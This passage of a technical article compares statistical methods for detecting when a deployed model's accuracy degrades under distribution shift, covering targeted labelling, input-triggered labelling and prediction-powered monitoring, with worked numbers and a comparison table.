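| 12 benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Loans | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The method did not do best on every measure. For the F1 score on loans with missing data, assuming no change gave the smallest error. These experiments also favour the method because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. Its errors were larger when four faults occurred together and it accounted for only some of them.

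They then followed the music-subscription model over 12 weeks. They added five faults, and outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to match, but fixing this would have gained little. The method correctly identified fixing a faulty table of payment types as the most valuable repair. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units, which the method found only when it included the population change. A repair can do harm by some measures, as in week 12, when updating old listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

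The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the added faults, as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from one week to the next. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. A likely explanation is that similar customers had become more likely to cancel. The weighting cannot reproduce such a change because it assumes that outcomes keep the same relation to the variables it uses.

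### Labelling the cases that look new

A few labels from deployment can replace some of these assumptions. Rabanser and colleagues label the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then check the deployed model's accuracy on them. If accuracy is much lower than on the reference data, they treat the shift as harmful. They used this check to judge the slanted sixes in MNIST harmless. They report that it needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 labels for a window of 10,000. They acknowledge that having someone to label the images is a strong assumption.

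Checking the model on the most unusual inputs makes it easier to find harm confined to a small share of inputs. Suppose a new scanner produces 10% of a hospital's images, and the model is right on 60% of these and 90% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 87%. Among 50 random images, it would get about 43 or 44 right, close to the 45 expected without a shift. If the 50 most unusual images all come from the new scanner, it would get only about 30 right. Before comparing the loss with its tolerance, the hospital has to weight this 30-point drop in accuracy by the new scanner's share of images, which gives an overall loss of 3 points.

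Cao uses changes in the inputs to decide when to collect labels. Only the labels can trigger an alarm, so a benign shift alone cannot justify one. In normal conditions, the monitor labels at most 1% of cases on average. When a block of inputs looks different from the reference data, it labels every case in the next block.

This makes detection much faster when labels are scarce. With labels for 0.2% of cases before the shift, Cao's monitor detected harmful changes in the income data after 1,245 to 2,230 cases on average. The best of three monitors that ignored the inputs took at least 12 times as long, partly because a monitor that labels one case in 500 has to wait for its next label.

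The method is weak when the inputs stay the same. Cao simulated this by changing whether predictions were correct without changing the inputs. Even with a 1% labelling rate, the monitor failed to detect the change within 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs. With some routine labelling added, it detected the change in every run, after about 9,600 cases on average.

Even a benign shift can require many labels. When the income model was applied in DC, where its error rate fell, the monitor labelled about 99.8% of cases. The method also assumes that each label arrives before the next case, which may be realistic for expert review but not for a diagnosis that takes months.

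### Correcting model-made labels

The prediction-powered monitor described earlier corrects many model-made labels with a few true ones. At each step, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rate as

η × (model-made error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (model-made error rate on labelled cases)

where a model-made error rate is the share of predictions that differ from the model-made labels. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on those labels. With η = 1, the earlier example gives 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%. With η = 0, the method uses only true labels.

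The benefit is a more precise estimate. In that example, 100 true labels alone give a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the true and model-made labels differ on whether the deployed model was wrong in only six of those 100 cases, adding 10,000 unlabelled cases reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, about what 210 true labels would give. Model-made labels help less when they differ from the true labels more often, so the monitor uses past data to adjust η.

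Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step and gradually added noise to the images. The model's average error exceeded the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only true labels. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm. In a test on a language model answering questions, the error exceeded the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only true labels did so at about step 530. Their method therefore saved only 30 to 40 labels, though better labelling models led to earlier alarms.

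The limit on false alarms holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the monitor is meant to represent. The first diagnoses to be confirmed may not be a random sample.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method assumes, what it needs from deployment and which harmful shifts it is likely to miss.

| Method | Main assumption | Needs from deployment | Harmful shifts it may miss |
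|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimator (Amoukou and colleagues) | Mistaken flags do not become more common | Inputs | Concept shift, and errors on kinds of case that the estimator considers easy |
| Counterfactual testing (Leest and colleagues) | The logs identify the faults, and outcomes keep the same relation to the variables used for weighting | Inputs and system logs | Concept shift and unrecorded faults |
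| Targeted labelling (Rabanser and colleagues) | The harm affects inputs that have become more common | Inputs and a few chosen labels | New errors on familiar inputs |
| Input-triggered labelling (Cao) | The harm comes with a change in the inputs, unless the monitor also labels routinely | Inputs and prompt labels | Concept shift, if there is no routine labelling |
| Prediction-powered monitoring (Zhang and colleagues) | The labelled cases are a random sample | Inputs and a steady supply of labels | Small or brief losses, and losses confined to a small group |

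The suitability filter, Detectron and D3M also work without new labels and, like the error estimator, cannot detect pure concept shift. In the earlier example of the flip in group B, the first two methods in the table would detect nothing, and targeted labelling would never begin because no input shift would trigger it.

Twenty random labels can reveal a loss that large, but smaller losses require many more. A single test needs about 670 random labels to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, even if the reference accuracy is known exactly. Model-made labels as useful as those in the example above would reduce the number of random labels needed to a little over 300.
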